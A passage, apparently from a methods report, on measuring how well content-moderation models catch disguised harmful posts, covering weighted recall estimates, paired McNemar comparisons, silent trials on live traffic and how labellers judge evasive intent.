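| Highest score from any model | Posts | Read | Weight of each | Evasive posts found | Estimated total | Caught by the tested model (weighted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 10,000 | 5,000 | 2 | 90 | 180 | 162 |
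| Middle | 200,000 | 10,000 | 20 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| Low | 9,790,000 | 10,000 | 979 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The tested model caught 81 of the 90 evasive posts in the high band and 1 of the 4 in the middle band. Its recall is 70% (182 ÷ 260) with weights, but would appear to be 87% without them.

The low band makes even the weighted figure unreliable. If labellers had found a single evasive post there, it would have counted as 979 missed posts and cut the estimated recall to 15%. They found none in 10,000, which is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 in 10,000. At that upper limit, there would be more than 2,900 missed posts and recall would be 6%.

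The rate of 33 per million calculated above would mean 328 evasive posts, 68 of them in the low band. The true recall would then be 55%, but labellers would have to read about 144,000 low-scoring posts to find one of those 68.

Evasive posts that get a low score from every model are the most successful evasions and the hardest to count. An operator can find more of them by sampling more heavily from posts with other signs of trouble, such as user reports or earlier violations by the same account. It can account for the rest only by reporting recall as a range.

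### Comparing two models on the same posts

The difference in recall between two models is easier to measure than the recall of either, because both can classify the same posts, for example a set of 100 evasive ones.

| | Ordinary arm catches | Ordinary arm misses |
|---|---|---|
| Generated arm catches | 55 | 17 |
| Generated arm misses | 5 | 23 |

The generated arm catches 72 posts and the ordinary arm 60. McNemar's test uses only the 22 posts on which they disagree, 17 caught only by the generated arm and 5 only by the ordinary arm. If the arms were equally good, a split at least this uneven in either direction would occur about 1.7% of the time. A test that treated the two sets of posts as separate would give about 7%.

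The same gain is less convincing when the models disagree more often. If the split were 32 to 20, the gain would still be 12 points, but chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 13% of the time.

The smallest gain that a test is likely to detect is roughly

2.8 × √(d ÷ n)

where n is the number of posts and d is the share on which the models disagree. This gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of that size at the 5% level. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), two methods disagreed on 35 of 200 questions, so the smallest detectable difference was 8.3 points. With 100 evasive posts and disagreement on 22%, it is 13 points. Detecting a gain of 5 points at the same rate of disagreement would take about 690 evasive posts.

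Without pairing, the test would usually need many more items. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of language models on shared questions and found that pairing typically cut the number of items needed by more than half.

McNemar's test gives every post equal weight, so it doesn't suit a sample selected by score. For such a sample, researchers can calculate the weighted difference in recall and estimate its uncertainty by repeatedly resampling accounts. McNemar's test also compares only two particular trained models, so researchers need to see the gain across several training runs on each training set before concluding that one set is better.

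### A silent trial on live traffic

A silent trial, also called a shadow deployment, runs a new model without letting its decisions take effect. The term is common in medicine, where *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 such studies published between 2015 and 2025. A silent trial tests a moderation model on the actual mix of posts without exposing users to its mistakes.

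A silent run can quickly reveal errors that a prepared test set missed. *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a monitor for an AI agent that passed its offline tests. On its first silent run, a rule meant to catch repeated filler text flagged a star-rating field that about ten sources shared. The developers fixed the rule that day, and the monitor then ran for 26 days without a false alarm.

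A longer trial can also show how performance changes over time. *From prediction to practice* tested a model that predicted missed hospital appointments. Its AUC was 0.61 over 13 months, down from 0.65 in earlier validation, partly because the mix of appointments had changed. New slang could similarly lower a moderation model's performance.

The posts on which the old and new models disagree are the most useful to label. For example, both models could run on 10 million posts, and people could read every post that either one flags.

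| Flagged by | Evasive | Plainly harmful | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 135 | 3,200 | 7,210 |
| New model only | 60 | 150 | 2,790 |
| Old model only | 15 | 120 | 2,765 |

The new model catches 195 evasive posts and the old one 150, a 30% increase, with almost the same number of false alarms. This comparison avoids the problem of low-scoring posts. Recall is the number of evasive posts caught divided by the total number of evasive posts, and that total is the same for both models, so it cancels out of the ratio. The increase is 30% whether the total is 328, in which case recall rises from 46% to 59%, or 1,000, in which case it rises from 15% to 19.5%.

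Disagreements between the old and new models are hard to interpret without labels. A post that only the new model flags may be an evasion that the old model missed or a new false alarm, and in this example 93% of them are false alarms. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) compared using instructions and using examples to tell models what to flag. The two methods gave the same label to 82.4% of posts. Where they disagreed, the method based on examples flagged more, but human checks showed that this was mostly overflagging. Labellers should not know which model flagged a post, since they might favour the new model.

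Labelling is often the weakest part of silent trials. The medical review found that far fewer studies checked a model's outputs against what had happened to patients than reported measures such as AUC. *Operationalizing AI for Good* (2025) describes a trial in which a new classifier of news articles ran beside the existing system for two weeks. The team labelled 1,000 articles sampled across the range of the classifier's confidence and used the labels to adjust its thresholds. A study of transfer would need to set the threshold on one set of posts and measure the result on another.

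A silent trial can still overstate the new model's advantage over the old one. Because the old model continues to block posts during the trial, some users rewrite theirs until they get past it. Nobody has yet tried to evade the new model, so its advantage may shrink after launch.

To credit the generated cases for a gain, the operator must also run the ordinary arm silently, and should then publish counts and confidence intervals. *SIRF* (2026), which describes a risk-control model in commercial use, gives only relative production results, without confidence intervals. It says these results corroborate that the system works but do not measure the size of its effect.

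### Who decides that a post is evasive

Labellers have to decide whether each test post breaks the policy and, separately, whether its author altered or phrased it to get past moderation. They can usually make the first judgement by reading the post, but the second concerns the author's intent.

An operator's records can provide better evidence of that than the text alone. If an account posts an insult, the filter blocks it, and the same account posts it again a minute later with a hyphen in the middle, the purpose is fairly clear. But such cases over-represent people whose first attempt failed, and miss those who knew the right code word from the start. A study could therefore sort harmful posts into three grades:

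- confirmed evasion, where the records show a blocked post and an altered repeat
- probable evasion, where labellers agree that the wording has no other likely purpose
- unclear cases, such as a misspelling that could be a slip

Reporting recall for each grade would show whether the result depends on guesses about intent.

The choice of labellers also affects the first question. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2022 study in which annotators with more racist views tended to rate anti-Black language as less toxic and African American English as more toxic. Members of a community may also disagree with each other. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) reports that automated moderation does not capture communities' varied attitudes towards reclaimed language. At least one labeller should know the community in question, and the study should record disagreements as well as the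 majority's decision.

For generated cases, labellers must check that the rewrite kept the original's harmful meaning. They should read the rewrite without seeing the original, as a real audience would, and write down what they think it means. A second person can then compare that answer with the original. If labellers can't work out the meaning, the case should not go into training as harmful, even if the model fails to flag it.

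Language models can do much of the first reading, but small error rates matter when the target is rare. Dobi and colleagues give the formula

measured prevalence = r × θ + f × (1 − θ)

where θ is the true prevalence, r is the labeller's recall and f is its false positive rate. If 33 posts per million are evasive and the labeller wrongly marks 0.1% of the others, it produces about 1,000 false detections for at most 33 real ones. People would have to check every post that it marks as evasive. They would also have to read some that it marks as harmless, since a language model may miss the same disguises as the moderation model.

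Some common ways of checking labels can also miss disguised harmful content. Markov and colleagues audited OpenAI's labels partly by reviewing posts to which the model gave a probability of harm above 50%, which would miss harmful posts whose disguise gave them a low score. They also flagged training examples as possibly mislabelled when a model trained on the other half of the data disagreed with the label. This is reasonable for training data if every arm gets the same treatment, but correcting test labels this way would favour the model whose disagreements were used to find the errors.

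### What each result permits one to say

The table assumes that the study used the controls above.

| Result | Permitted claim |
|---|---|
| The miss rate falls on fresh cases from the same generator | The model can learn to catch this generator's output |
| Recall rises on a held-out generator or dataset | The gain extends beyond one generator, but its effect on real evasion is unknown |
| On later real evasion, the generated arm beats the baseline but does not clearly beat the ordinary arm | Adding data helped, but the study has not shown that the disguises did |
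| On later real evasion, the generated arm beats the ordinary arm, with no rise in false alarms on odd-looking harmless text | Training on the generated cases transferred to the kinds of evasion in the sample, on this platform and in this period |
| The same gain, but with more false alarms on dialect or reclaimed slurs | Recall improved, but partly or wholly because the model flags unusual writing |
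| The mixed arm beats the real arm | Generated cases add something even when some real ones are available |
| The generated and ordinary arms do not differ clearly, and the interval includes gains worth having | The study was too small to tell |
| The generated and ordinary arms do not differ clearly, and the interval excludes any gain worth having | This generator's disguises gave no useful transfer to the evasion in the sample |
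| In a silent trial, the generated arm catches more evasive posts than the ordinary arm, with no more false alarms | The generated cases improve detection on current traffic, before evaders respond |
| The gain remains after launch, or when people attack the new model | The gain has lasted for the period, or against the attackers, that the study covered |
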